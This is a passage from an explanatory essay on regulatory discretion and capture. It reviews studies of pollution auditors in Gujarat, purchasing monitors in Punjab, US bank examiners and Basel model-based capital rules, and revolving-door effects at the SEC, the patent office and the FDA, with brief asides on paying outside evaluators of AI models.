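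The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. Plants in the comparison group continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other 233 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool. Pay was a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees in the second, depending on accuracy. Independent technical staff repeated the measurements after a random fifth of the visits, usually within about a week, and the auditors knew this might happen.

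The researchers looked for readings suspiciously close to the legal limit. The table shows the share of readings for particulates, such as soot and dust, that were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit.

| Who chose and paid the auditor | Auditors' reports | Independent back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| The plant | 73% | 19% |
| The researchers, at random and from a central pool | 39% | 14% |

The gap between auditors' reports and the back-checks fell from 54 percentage points to 25, and the pattern was the same for the other pollutants. Some false reporting continued, and about three in ten plants in each group filed no audit, often without punishment.

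More honest reports also led plants to pollute less. A survey about six months after the last audits found pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower at the treated plants. Pande and Ryan report that the reductions came mainly from the plants with the highest readings, for which the board reserves its harshest penalties. Plants presumably cleaned up because they expected the board to learn how much they polluted. Doubling inspections over much the same period had an estimated effect about half as large, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

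The reform changed several things at once: auditors no longer depended on the plant for work, they faced back-checks, and they earned nearly twice the average fee. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effects of these changes. The auditors had volunteered from the same certified pool that served the other plants, so the results suggest that they had the skill to report accurately but little reason to do so while the plant was the client.

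Companies also hire the auditors who check their accounts and the agencies that rate their credit, and some AI companies pay the outside evaluators who test their models. Pande and Ryan see the same danger in carbon offsets, which let a buyer count emission cuts made elsewhere. Verra, the leading certifier, requires offset projects to hire their own auditors. Projects calculate their emission cuts from a baseline, and researchers have found large differences between these baselines and what would probably have happened without the projects.

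Better measurement can make fixed rules more workable too. In 2019, after plants in Surat, Gujarat, had installed continuous emissions monitors, regulators launched a particulate emissions permit market that the researchers had helped design. Such a market requires each plant to hold enough permits to cover its emissions, which leaves officials little to decide about individual plants. In a randomised trial with 342 plants, those in the market emitted 20 to 30 percent less than those outside it. Part of the case for letting inspectors choose which plants to visit therefore depends on the board's poor information and weakens as measurement improves.

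### Purchasing officers in Punjab

Officials who check others' work can also cause harm by using their powers badly. In Punjab, officers who buy supplies for the government need approval from monitors, who check that the officers have followed the rules. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment, run with the provincial government, on 600 officers in 26 districts. The experiment shifted authority from monitors to some officers, gave others performance pay, gave a third group both, and left a comparison group with neither.

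Autonomy alone cut the prices that officers paid by 9 percent, with no loss of quality. The effect was stronger where monitors tended to delay approvals until the end of the fiscal year. Performance pay had little effect overall, but it lowered prices where monitors approved purchases promptly.

Records of officers' time show the same division. Bandiera and colleagues found that officers with more autonomy spent more time on purchasing, but that this lowered prices only where monitors caused delays. An officer with a slow monitor could do little to earn a bonus, because he had to wait for the monitor's signature. Where the monitor was prompt, taking power away from the monitor removed no obstacle, and rewarding effort was more useful.

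In a 2019 draft of the paper, Bandiera and colleagues explain the results with a simple model. Autonomy lets officers use what they know, and rules stop them from enriching themselves. But the monitors who enforce the rules have private aims too. The best arrangement therefore depends on whether the officers' or the monitors' goals are closer to the organisation's.

The experiment complicates the usual contrast between rules and discretion. A strict rule for purchasing officers gives monitors the power to approve, refuse or delay purchases, so some of the discretion has moved from the officers to the monitors. The experiment does not show that monitors took favours in return for approvals, and their delays may have come from caution or overwork. Firms seeking favours would still have reason to court whoever holds that power, however little freedom the rules leave to everyone else.

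### What the experiments leave open

The results fit the delegation models, in which discretion works better when officials share the government's aims and cases differ widely. The Gujarat inspectors could tell, to a limited extent, which plants deserved attention, and the Punjab officers mostly used their freedom to get better prices. The Gujarat auditors formally had less room for judgment than either group, yet they produced unreliable reports because they depended on the plants for their income. Rules on qualifications and rotation did not correct this, but changing who selected, paid and checked the auditors made their reports much more reliable.

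None of the experiments varied how hard firms tried to influence officials, and none shows whether wider discretion attracts more of that influence. Testing this would require giving some officials more discretion and tracking for years how firms respond. Each experiment gave or removed authority for a short period, and firms had little time to adapt and little reason to expect the change to last. The results are therefore better evidence about how existing officials use discretion than about how lasting discretion would affect them.

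The agencies may also be unusual, since a government that invites economists to randomise its work and inspect its records is probably less captured than one that refuses. None of these experiments covered the writing of requirements, when defenders of discretion expect industry to weaken rules the most.

Back-checks and accuracy bonuses depend on agreement about what the right answer is. A technician can usually sample the air in a factory chimney in 30 to 45 minutes, and a second team can return within days to repeat the measurement. Researchers can likewise compare what two offices paid for similar supplies. That agreement does not yet exist for tests of the most serious risks of frontier AI, so paying an evaluator for accuracy would be much harder.

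## How bank examiners use discretion and how banks exploit rules

The experiments in Gujarat and Punjab briefly changed officials' powers. American banking offers a longer record, because state and federal examiners have taken turns applying the same rules to the same banks since the mid-1990s. Banks also face some of the most detailed rules of any industry, and several of those rules depend on numbers the banks produce themselves.

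Regulation sets limits for banks, such as the minimum capital they must hold. Capital is the funding that belongs to a bank's owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. Supervision means checking individual banks and making them correct problems. American banks publish quarterly accounts called Call Reports. Examiners also visit each bank every 12 or 18 months to read its internal documents, review its loans and meet its managers.

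An examination ends with a CAMELS rating, which covers capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (the ability to pay out cash on demand) and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners score each component from 1, the best, to 5, then choose an overall rating on the same scale, which need not be the average. A rating of 3 or worse brings closer supervision and higher deposit insurance premiums, and it can block a merger or a new branch. The ratings are confidential. At any time, about nine in ten banks have a 1 or a 2.

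### State and federal examiners take turns

A bank with a state charter answers to both that state and a federal agency. The agency is the Federal Reserve if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System, and otherwise the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Because of a 1994 law meant to cut red tape, state and federal teams take turns leading examinations of banks rated 1 or 2, except the largest ones.

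Banks can choose their regulator by changing their charter, which makes it hard to study the effects of different regulators. The mortgage lender Countrywide, for example, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007, after its previous federal regulators had become more critical of its lending. A comparison of banks under lenient and strict regulators would therefore mix the regulators' effects with differences between the banks that choose them. The rotation between federal and state examiners avoids this problem because it follows a fixed schedule. A bank has no reason to be in worse shape in federal years than in state years, so researchers can compare each bank with itself.

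In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2013, final version 2014), Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues compared how federal and state examiners rated banks from 1996 to 2010. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who reversed some of this by upgrading more often.

| Share of rating changes made by | Federal examiners | State examiners |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
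| Downgrades to 3, 4 or 5 | 69% | 31% |
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

The gap appeared in all six components and was widest for management, where examiners have the most room for judgment. Banks also reported more bad loans, higher capital ratios and lower profits in federal years. Some of these changes began as a federal examination approached, so banks apparently knew which examiners were tougher and prepared for them. Such preparation would make the measured gap in ratings smaller than the true one.

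In states where state ratings were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed, more could not repay the government aid they took in the financial crisis, and the FDIC recovered less from the assets of failed banks. A wide gap between the two ratings at a bank also predicted severe trouble there later. Agarwal and colleagues read this as a sign that lenient examiners delayed repairs. The comparison between states is weaker evidence than the rotation, because a weak local economy could both make examiners lenient and cause banks to fail.

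State officials seem to be much more lenient when the local economy is weak. Of the explanations that Agarwal and colleagues tested, local unemployment had the largest effect on leniency, and thin budgets and less qualified staff also contributed. The researchers found no support for what they call the corruption hypothesis, which includes the prospect of a later job in banking (the next section looks at examiners' careers directly).

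The abstract of the paper's 2012 draft listed "regulatory capture by industry constituents" among the explanations for this result, whereas the 2013 version refers to how much regulators care about the local economy. The second wording fits the evidence better. An official who spares a bank to protect local jobs is serving a public interest, though perhaps a short-sighted one, and nobody has shown that the banks caused the leniency. But banks can influence regulators without asking for anything, because a state that becomes strict risks losing banks to its neighbours or to a national charter. Some state banking departments advertise their "accessibility" as an advantage of a state charter, and banks' choice of which state to enter is related to the gap between state and federal ratings there.

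### The state supervisors' reply

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents the state officials, responded to an early draft in March 2012. CSBS (2012) complained that the researchers had not consulted any state regulator and that their opening example, the collapse of Washington Mutual, concerned a bank that no state supervised. It also objected to the method, arguing that no examination belongs to one side alone because state and federal teams share information and often attend each other's meetings. In a joint examination, it said, the "lead agency" manages the process but does not decide the rating by itself. It added that examiners can change a rating between visits, as many did during the financial crisis.

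These objections probably do not refute the evidence that state examiners were more lenient. Close consultation should have made state and federal ratings more alike, so it cannot explain a large and regular gap. Agarwal and colleagues also got the same results when they left out the larger banks that have joint examinations. CSBS had pointed out that, in the draft, the FDIC both downgraded and upgraded more often than the states for most banks in the sample. In the 2013 version, the FDIC made 60 percent of those banks' downgrades but only 46 percent of their upgrades.

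CSBS's objection that a harsher rating is not necessarily a correct one is harder to answer. State officials may know that a local slump is temporary, or may get a bank to fix its problems without a downgrade. CSBS called supervision "as much about art as it is about science." It also noted that the most damaging leniency of the crisis was toward the largest banks, which federal agencies oversaw. According to FDIC board minutes from November 2008, Citigroup's liquidity had a rating of 3 while its national banks were close to running out of cash. The rotation study covers about 80 percent of American commercial banks but only 38 percent of their assets, so it cannot show how federal officials treat the largest banks.

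### How much depends on the individual examiner

Ratings also vary within each agency. *Weighted Noise* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) studied the lead examiners who head the visiting teams. It predicted each rating from the bank's accounts, its state and the date, and counted the difference between the actual and predicted ratings as discretion. That difference includes both what an examiner learned on the visit and the examiner's own leanings. Agencies rotate lead examiners among the banks in their area, and the tougher ones did not get weaker banks, so the assignment was close to random. The banks therefore cannot be the reason if one examiner's ratings are regularly harsher than predicted and another's are regularly milder.

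The differences were large enough to matter to banks. *Noisy Experts?*, the 2024 working paper with an earlier version of these results, covers 13,020 examinations by 2,272 lead examiners between 1998 and early 2020. It estimates a 4.2 percent chance per examination that a bank whose accounts merit a 2 gets a 3 or worse purely because of who examines it. Another 5 percent of such banks get a 1. When a tough examiner worsens a bank's rating by one point, the bank's capital ratio rises by 24 percent of the typical level within a year and its lending grows much more slowly. The effects last for up to three years. Banks in states with unpredictable examiners also hold more capital and lend less before any downgrade.

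Much of the disagreement comes from how examiners combine the six scores. Management receives nearly half the weight, though an equal split would give it a sixth. Examiners also differ in how much weight they give even fairly objective matters such as capital. Suppose two examiners agree that a bank deserves a 3 for management and a 2 for everything else. One who gives management half the weight gets 2.5 and may well settle on a 3. One who gives it a fifth gets 2.2 and will probably settle on a 2, with no further consequences for the bank.

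Even so, examiners' judgment contains useful information. A harsh rating may predict trouble, but it also prompts the bank to avoid it. To separate these effects, the researchers looked at loans made before the examination, which the rating could hardly change. Those loans went on to perform worse where examiners had been harsher than the accounts suggested. The ratings also predicted problems better than a simple model that used only the accounts. Machine-learning models did better than the ratings at narrow forecasting tasks but did not reproduce the examiners' overall assessments.

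On this evidence, moderate limits on discretion would improve the ratings. Examiners who departed most from the accounts predicted trouble no better than their colleagues, and a fixed reweighting of the component scores predicted loan performance better than the examiners' overall ratings did. Examiners would still use their judgment to set the component scores.

The economist Rafael Repullo thinks this conclusion goes a little too far. In *Comments by Rafael Repullo on Weighted Noise* (2025), he notes that the difference between high-discretion examiners and the rest is only marginally significant. He also doubts that anyone can separate useful private knowledge from noise, because such knowledge is always imprecise. Some noise may also help if it makes banks more careful, as in his own model of supervision. He does confirm that examiners often disagree. When state and federal teams examined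 the same bank at the same time and reported separately, their overall ratings differed in 28 percent of cases and their management ratings in 31 percent.

Other researchers, using a similar method, view discretion more favourably. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) studied ratings of 2,593 bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, from 2005 to 2023. Financial and market data explained 70 to 80 percent of the variation in ratings, and they conclude that the remainder is information rather than noise. Rimmy Tomy, an accounting scholar at the University of Chicago, objects that the remainder also contains measurement error and the effect of anything the model left out, and that treating it as exactly measured makes the results look more certain than they are (Tomy 2026).

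These studies provide little direct evidence about capture, which shifts decisions consistently in the industry's favour, whereas noise shifts them both ways. But noise makes capture harder to detect. When honest examiners disagree this often, one lenient rating is not evidence that a bank has influenced the examiner, and an examiner who does favour banks can look like one who interprets the files differently. Telling the two apart would require comparing a long run of an examiner's ratings with those of colleagues.

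Europe already restricts examiners in roughly the way that *Weighted Noise* recommends. Buch (2025), in *Comments on the paper by Sumit Agarwal, Bernardo Morais, Amit Seru*, describes the system that she oversees at the European Central Bank. Supervisors gather data, a formula produces a score, and supervisors may then adjust it within a set range. As in the delegation models, the range has a floor and a ceiling around a starting point that the supervisor does not choose. A separate unit compares the results with those of similar banks to find outliers. Oprica and Bobeică (2026), in *The role of judgement in supervisory scores and additional capital requirements*, examined how supervisors use this freedom. According to Buch's summary, they found that supervisors adjust scores often but respond in similar ways to the same signals, such as rising bad loans. Supervisors also refuse to let strength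 in one area cancel out a serious weakness in another, which a plain average would do. Buch is hardly a neutral judge of a system she oversees, and supervisors who respond in similar ways could all be making the same mistake.

### Closing failing banks

American law leaves examiners much less freedom over banks close to failure. A 1991 law tightens restrictions on a bank as its capital falls through a series of thresholds. An undercapitalised bank must limit its growth and submit a plan within 45 days to restore its capital. If its capital falls further, it may have to raise new capital or sell parts of its business. Once its tangible equity (its capital excluding assets such as goodwill) falls to 2 percent of total assets, its regulator must place it in receivership within 90 days, unless it has an adequate plan to recover.

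Falling below the 2 percent line makes a bank much more likely to end up in an FDIC resolution, which usually means a sale to another bank. *Fighting Failure* (Ivanov and Karolyi, 2021) compared banks just above and just below the line. Between 10 and 25 percent of those just above it ended up in resolution, compared with 60 to 80 percent of those just below. After adjusting for other differences, the jump at the line was about 53 percentage points. Banks did not cluster just above 2 percent, as they would if they could manipulate the figure to stay above the line.

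The line does not remove discretion, however. In most years more banks fell below it than the FDIC resolved, which suggests that regulators chose forbearance for some of them. During the financial crisis, regulators closed many banks that had not yet reached it. The rule also requires the FDIC to choose the resolution that is cheapest for the insurance fund, which causes harm that the rule's drafters largely ignored. Within three years of a resolution, private employment in the counties where the bank operated was about 3 to 5 percent lower, so state examiners have some reason to worry about local jobs. The buyers were usually much larger banks, and lending to small businesses fell in the less urban counties.

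Rules that require action when a bank's equity falls below a threshold depend on the bank reporting its equity accurately. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, used confidential records of more than 200,000 examinations between 2000 and 2023 to study how banks arrive at the figures they report. Banks have some discretion over when to admit that a loan has gone bad, which reduces their equity. After an examination, many banks correct accounts they have already filed. In failing banks, equity fell by about 9 percent of assets over the last five years, and about 4 points of that decline followed such corrections. When examiners visited a bank in its last year before failing, it had a 30 percent chance of then revising its equity downwards and a 2 percent chance of revising it upwards. Federal examinations led to more corrections than state ones.

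Supervisors also usually choose the day on which a bank closes. Of the 557 commercial banks that failed after 2000, all but 28 failed on a Friday, the FDIC's preferred day. Before federal deposit insurance, failures were spread evenly over the week. The revised abstract by Correia and colleagues describes closures as decisions based on hard information about equity, which supervision partly produces. The rule depends on examiners willing to press a bank's managers about bad loans, though it looks automatic from outside.

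This helps explain why the rule so often takes effect too late. Only about a quarter of the banks that failed had first faced the law's formal corrective measures, known as prompt corrective action. Banks often reach the lowest threshold just before they fail, after years of losses that their accounts did not show. By accepting a bank's view of its loans, a lenient examiner can therefore delay the rule without breaking it.

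Correia and colleagues used the rotation between federal and state examinations to find out how much strictness matters. They compared healthy banks due for a federal examination in the 18 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008 with healthy banks due for a state one. The two groups had similar size, profits and ratings beforehand. The early examination had lasting effects because overstretched supervisors then concentrated on the banks they had already identified as weak.

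Strict supervision raised the chance that a bank would fail during the crisis by 3.2 percentage points, in a sample where only about 3.4 percent of banks failed. It also led failing banks to close about a year sooner. Losses to the insurance fund were lower by about 9 percent of the bank's assets, compared with an average loss of about 23 percent, though Correia and colleagues base that estimate on only 116 failures and it narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5 percent level. But total loans at strictly supervised banks grew by about 6 percentage points less between mid-2008 and the end of 2013, and these banks cut branches and staff.

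This can be true even though, as noted earlier, states with lenient examiners had more bank failures. Leniency in good years may let banks take risks that later make them fail, while strictness in a crisis closes banks that are already insolvent instead of letting them gamble on a recovery.

Tomy concludes from the crisis results only that stricter supervision works better than lenient supervision at forcing losses into the open. Every bank in the comparison had a supervisor, so the results do not show what supervision achieves compared with none. Tomy also points out that neither this study nor that of Beyhaghi and colleagues shows how much discretion or strictness would be best, since strictness also reduces credit. The result is still useful for the question of capture because the two groups of examiners had the same law and formal powers, so the difference in outcomes came from their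 incentives and resources rather than from how much discretion they had.

Supervisors' ability to foresee failures is more doubtful. In the year before they failed, 70 percent of banks were rated 5, and only 7 percent were rated 1 or 2. Tomy considers this an easy test, because simple accounting ratios can also predict failure a year ahead, and examiners may wait to give a 5 until the trouble is obvious. At longer horizons, the ratings predicted failure less well than the accounts did. Correia and colleagues scored each predictor on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For failures four to five years away, ratings scored 0.66 on data not used to build the model, against 0.78 for a combination of solvency, funding and loan growth. Examiners' judgment thus adds to the accounts in the near term, but a rule that responded to rapid loan growth might have given an earlier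 warning.

### Rules that rely on the bank's own models

CSBS ended its letter by complaining about the opposite error. Before the financial crisis, it wrote, the largest international banks had worked to quantify all their risks to justify much lower capital. Basel II, the second version of the Basel Accord, made this possible by accepting banks' own estimates of the risk that borrowers default.

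The basic Basel rule requires a bank to hold capital equal to at least 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets. Under the standard approach, the regulator sets the weights. A loan to a company without a credit rating usually has a weight of 100 percent, so a $100 loan requires $8 of capital. Under the model-based approach, the bank estimates the probability that the borrower will default within a year, and a fixed formula turns that estimate into a weight, leaving officials no discretion over the calculation.

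The reward for a low estimate is large. With the accord's usual assumptions (the bank loses 45 percent of a loan when the borrower defaults, and the loan has two and a half years to run), the Basel II formula for large corporate loans gives these requirements:

| Estimated chance of default within a year | Capital required for a $100 loan |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | $8.45 |
| 1.0% | $7.39 |
| 0.5% | $5.57 |

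If the true probability of default is 1.5 percent, a bank that reports 1 percent cuts its required capital by an eighth, and one that reports 0.5 percent cuts it by a third. The estimate is hard to prove wrong because most borrowers repay either way, and it takes years of defaults across many loans to reveal a bias of half a point.

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), the economists Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig tested whether banks took advantage of this. German banks adopted the model-based approach one loan portfolio at a time, so the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under the standard approach. The banks' models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Loans under the models defaulted more often than loans under the standard approach, even though the rules treated them as safer. The banks also charged higher interest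 on them, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk and left it out of the figures they gave the regulator.

Banks with more to gain from low estimates understated risk more, so honest error is a less likely explanation. The largest banks gained most, because building models that meet the regulator's standards is expensive and mainly large banks did it. Their lower capital requirements let them expand lending and take business from smaller competitors. Stigler would have expected this of a regulated industry, though no official had to bend a rule.

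Not every rule fails this way. Banks did not manage to bunch just above the 2 percent closure line, for example. One difference is that examiners check the equity figure by visiting the bank and challenging its loan values, while a small team of supervisors has to approve the many estimates in a model. Supervisors still use judgment when they approve a model, and capture by sophistication is most likely at this stage because they are up against the bank's specialists. Basel II therefore moved discretion from the examiner to the bank and left the examiner with the harder job of spotting a bad estimate.

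The Basel Committee, which writes the accord, later limited that discretion. In 2017 it agreed on an "output floor", under which a bank's models can't reduce its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of what the standard approach would give. Banks can still understate their risks, but the floor limits how much they gain by doing so.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the argument over management ratings

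Silicon Valley Bank, a large Californian lender to technology firms, failed in March 2023 after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. It had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. The rules did not require the bank to deduct those losses from its regulatory capital, so its capital ratios still looked sound and would not have triggered any threshold in the 1991 law in time.

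Both sides of the argument over examiners' judgment cite Silicon Valley Bank's ratings. Correia and colleagues give the bank's rating as 2, or "satisfactory", which led critics to say that supervisors had missed its risks. *Noisy Experts?* gives it as 3. The figures are from different dates. Supervisors lowered the rating from 2 to 3 in the summer of 2022, about seven months before the bank failed, because they rated its management 3. Every other component stayed at 2, including liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, the two weaknesses that destroyed the bank. Examiners thus gave a warning through their most subjective score but not through the more objective ones. The warning came late, and it did not make the bank change course fast enough.

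Republican members of the House Financial Services Committee and witnesses for the banking industry have since called for limiting or abolishing the management score, according to American Banker's *Examiner discretion takes center stage in CAMELS debate*. Regulators and lawmakers have already moved to stop examiners from considering harm to a bank's reputation. Critics argue that examiners end up telling banks how to run their business. David Zaring, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, told Starling Insights about a related complaint that examiners judge managers by whether they have followed procedures to the letter.

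The evidence supports some limits on examiners' discretion but not abolishing it. Examiners weigh management heavily and disagree about it more than about the overall rating, and fixed weights would make the results more predictable. But the simple model that ignored examiners' judgment did worse than the examiners. The size of the limit also matters. If a rule had capped the weight on management at 30 percent, Silicon Valley Bank's scores would have averaged 2.3, and the bank would probably have kept its 2.

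The banks also want this discretion removed, and they would have little reason to campaign against it if it mainly served them. But they may dislike examiners' unpredictability more than their strictness, and the large banks that do most of the lobbying may have different interests from the small ones in the rotation studies. Outsiders cannot easily check who is right because, as Starling Insights notes, regulators reveal a bank's ratings only after it has collapsed. The public therefore learns about management ratings that failed to save a bank but not about those that led managers to fix a problem in time.

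## Regulators who leave for industry

Officials who regulate an industry can often earn more by working for it, or for the law firms that represent it. People call the movement of staff in both directions the revolving door. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that the prospect of a banking job made state examiners lenient, but they did not follow individual examiners' careers. Researchers who did follow careers have reached conflicting findings.

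The quid pro quo hypothesis holds that regulators go easy on firms that may later hire them. This can happen without a bargain, since officials may simply avoid annoying people they will soon ask for a job. The schooling hypothesis holds that firms hire regulators for their expertise, which officials build and display through demanding work. For a lawyer at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, who hopes to join a private law firm, the quid pro quo hypothesis predicts settling cases on lenient terms, while the schooling hypothesis predicts taking on a difficult fraud case and winning it.

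The hypotheses also differ on when firms hire regulators. If jobs reward leniency, regulators should leave for industry mostly when enforcement is slack. If firms pay for expertise, they should hire most when enforcement is intense and they need people who understand it.

Both hypotheses assume that officials have some discretion. An official whose every decision follows from a checklist has no favours to give and little chance to impress. Firms may still want to hire such an official, however, for an insider's knowledge of complicated rules.

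### Evidence that expertise pays

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used CVs posted online by more than 35,000 current and former American bank regulators. About 10 percent of the people in the sample moved between regulators and industry each year, according to a blog post on the paper by the economist Cochrane (2014). Moves into and out of regulation both rose when enforcement was intense, though departures rose less. Lucca and colleagues conclude that the schooling hypothesis fits this pattern better than the quid pro quo hypothesis. The evidence is indirect because CVs show when people changed jobs but not how strict they had been as regulators. Banks under pressure may also hire former regulators for their contacts at the agency.

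The same CVs show that agencies struggle to keep their staff. Chicago Booth's *How "Revolving Doors" between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88 percent of people who started working in regulation in 1988 were still there three years later, compared with 64 percent of those who started in 2008. The most educated left soonest. In some models, firms can win over regulators who do not understand their arguments. If that is right, these departures raise the risk of capture, however the people who left behaved in office.

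Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied financial firms that hired executives from US regulators between 2001 and 2015. Share prices rose by about 0.6 percent on the announcement, after adjusting for industry movements. Investors might have expected either favours or better management. But in the quarter after a hire, the firm-specific part of share-price volatility fell by about 7.5 percent of its average, and the firm borrowed less. The change did not occur when firms hired executives with no regulatory background, or people from an agency that did not regulate them. Shive and Forster found little sign of lighter fines in the two years before or after a hire. They saw only the enforcement that agencies make public, so they conclude that any quid pro quo is "not flagrant".

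The most direct evidence for schooling comes from SEC trial lawyers. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 of them who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting filed between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent later left for private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether prosecutors also brought criminal charges, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally. They did not count victories because the SEC settles 93 percent of its cases and may do so from either weakness or strength.

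SEC lawyers who later joined private firms won larger damages than their colleagues, but their cases were no more or less likely to involve criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. The difference was much clearer among those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC, where quid pro quo should be most tempting. Lawyers whose future employer was at the 75th percentile of specialisation in SEC defence won 28 percent higher damages than those whose employer was at the median. Their cases were also 6.8 percent more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4 percent more likely to involve charges against the chief executive. The result held after allowing for education and experience, a check on the possibility that better lawyers both win bigger cases and get better job offers.

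The study has a large gap because it misses cases that lawyers may have dropped before filing to please a firm. The SEC does not release data on people it investigated but did not charge. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before litigation. deHaan and colleagues tried to address the gap by examining cases with heavy press coverage, which lawyers could hardly drop, and found nothing unusual. They did find weaker results on some measures among lawyers who later joined firms that employed many former SEC staff, and among lawyers based in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, who later joined specialist firms.

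The schooling hypothesis also has trouble explaining which firms hire former SEC lawyers. Firms that sue companies on behalf of investors need much the same knowledge as firms that defend those companies, so expertise should be valuable to both. Yet according to an article in ProMarket, former SEC lawyers do not join the leading investor-side firms, even though that work can be just as lucrative. Goodwill at the SEC may explain this better, since it is worth more to defence firms.

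### Evidence of favours to future employers

The clearest evidence of leniency comes from the US patent office. A patent gives an inventor a temporary right to exclude competitors, so granting an undeserved one harms the public. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. Nearly all of these were law firms that file applications for inventors. Supervisors must approve junior examiners' decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann call this approval mostly a "rubber stamp" because supervisors are busy and their own targets reward output.

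The patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialist group of examiners, which allows fair comparisons. Examiners granted 63 percent of applications overall, but they were 8 to 12 percentage points more likely to grant a patent to a firm that later hired them. The gap remained when Tabakovic and Wollmann compared the same examiner's decisions on different firms' applications, and when they accounted for some firms' generally higher success rates.

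An examiner might simply have come to admire a firm that sent in good applications, and joined it for that reason. Several further results make this unlikely:

- Examiners were also 4 to 7 points more generous to other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer, which might have hired them but did not.
- Examiners tended to find jobs near their old universities, and those who later left were more generous to firms near their university. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such pattern.
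- The advantage for future employers averaged 16 points in years when private employers were hiring strongly and about 7 points in weak years.

The extra patents were also worse. Other patents cited them 21 to 27 percent less often than expected, and citations are a common, if rough, measure of an invention's importance. But the examiners who left were not poor at their jobs, since the patents they granted overall received 6 to 9 percent more citations than their colleagues' patents.

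In an article for the Cato Institute, Tabakovic and Wollmann argue that a lenient patent examiner can still impress a law firm, because an examiner can show skill while granting a patent, much as an academic reviewer can identify a paper's weaknesses and still recommend it. Firms also interview candidates, and they value knowledge of the patent office for its own sake.

Sometimes the agency itself has an interest in its officials being hired by industry. *How Firms, Bureaucrats, and Ministries Benefit from the Revolving Door* (2026), by the political scientist Trevor Incerti, covers the first job that each former Japanese civil servant took after leaving government. Senior officials from the elite economic ministries were more likely to join companies, and the companies benefited from hiring them. Incerti finds that ministries also direct benefits in ways that keep their officials valuable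 to employers. A ban on individual favours would not cover this, because the official who grants a benefit need not be the one who gets the job.

Counts of career moves are weak evidence of how regulators make decisions. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad tracked 55 reviewers who had approved cancer and blood-disease drugs at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from 2001 to 2010. According to KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma*, 26 had left the agency, and 15 of those went on to work or consult for drug companies. The FDA keeps its rejections secret, so the researchers could identify only reviewers who had approved drugs. They did not test whether those who left had been more lenient. Prasad thinks reviewers have a lot of freedom in cancer medicine, where the evidence is often open to interpretation. Joshua Sharfstein, a former FDA deputy commissioner,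 replied that with so many people examining each decision, one reviewer could hardly get away with a favour.

### Staff who hold down their own pay

Studies of people who have already left government cannot easily show whether the hope of an industry job changed their behaviour in office. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) identifies officials who were keeping open the option of an industry job while still in government. For one year after leaving, senior federal officials may not contact their old agency on another party's behalf, or represent or advise foreign entities. Most count as senior because their basic pay reaches a cutoff ($172,400 in 2021). An official who expects to lobby the agency after leaving therefore has a reason to keep their pay just below the cutoff.

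The researchers used about 22 million yearly pay records for federal civilian staff from 2004 to 2021. For each agency, they compared the number of people in each pay band with the number predicted by a smooth curve, allowing for the usual clusters at the top of pay grades. In 33 of 166 agencies, including the SEC and the FDIC, more people than predicted earned just under the cutoff and fewer earned just over it. When the researchers repeated the test at an invented cutoff $20,000 lower, only two agencies showed a cluster.

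In the 33 agencies, about half of the employees who would otherwise have earned slightly more than the cutoff stayed below it. They gave up at most about $6,400 a year, or 7.4 percent of the average salary. They had received more promotions and larger bonuses than comparable colleagues, and their progress slowed only as they neared the cutoff. They were also more likely to leave government. Those who left were more than twice as likely as the average leaver to become lobbyists, although very few leavers became lobbyists.

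An official who wants a job in industry may not favour it, so Kalmenovitz and colleagues used a change at the SEC to test for leniency. SEC staff were exempt from the pay-based limits until April 2014, and their salaries did not cluster below the cutoff until the exemption ended. The study compared SEC enforcement lawyers just above the cutoff, whose outside prospects had suddenly worsened, with those just below it. The two groups brought similar numbers of cases before 2014. Afterwards the lawyers above the cutoff brought more, and more of their cases involved fraud or went to court without a settlement. This result is what we would expect if officials trade leniency for jobs (quid pro quo), and the opposite of what the schooling theory predicts.

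This evidence is good but not conclusive. Lawyers could partly choose which side of the cutoff to be on, and the share below it rose from 64 percent before the change to 94 percent after it. On those figures, only about 60 yearly records from after the change are above the cutoff. These may belong to lawyers who planned to make a career at the SEC and would have worked hard on enforcement anyway.

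### Does autonomy make the revolving door worse?

The 33 agencies also have more autonomy, which is the most direct evidence linking discretion to the revolving door. Kalmenovitz and colleagues matched the agencies to political scientist Jennifer Selin's data on their legal powers.

| Share of agencies that can | Staff cluster below the cutoff | No cluster |
|---|---|---|
| File their own enforcement lawsuits | 33% | 11% |
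| Issue rules without White House review | 16% | 5% |
| Propose a budget without White House review | 17% | 7% |
| Raise their own funds | 54% | 37% |

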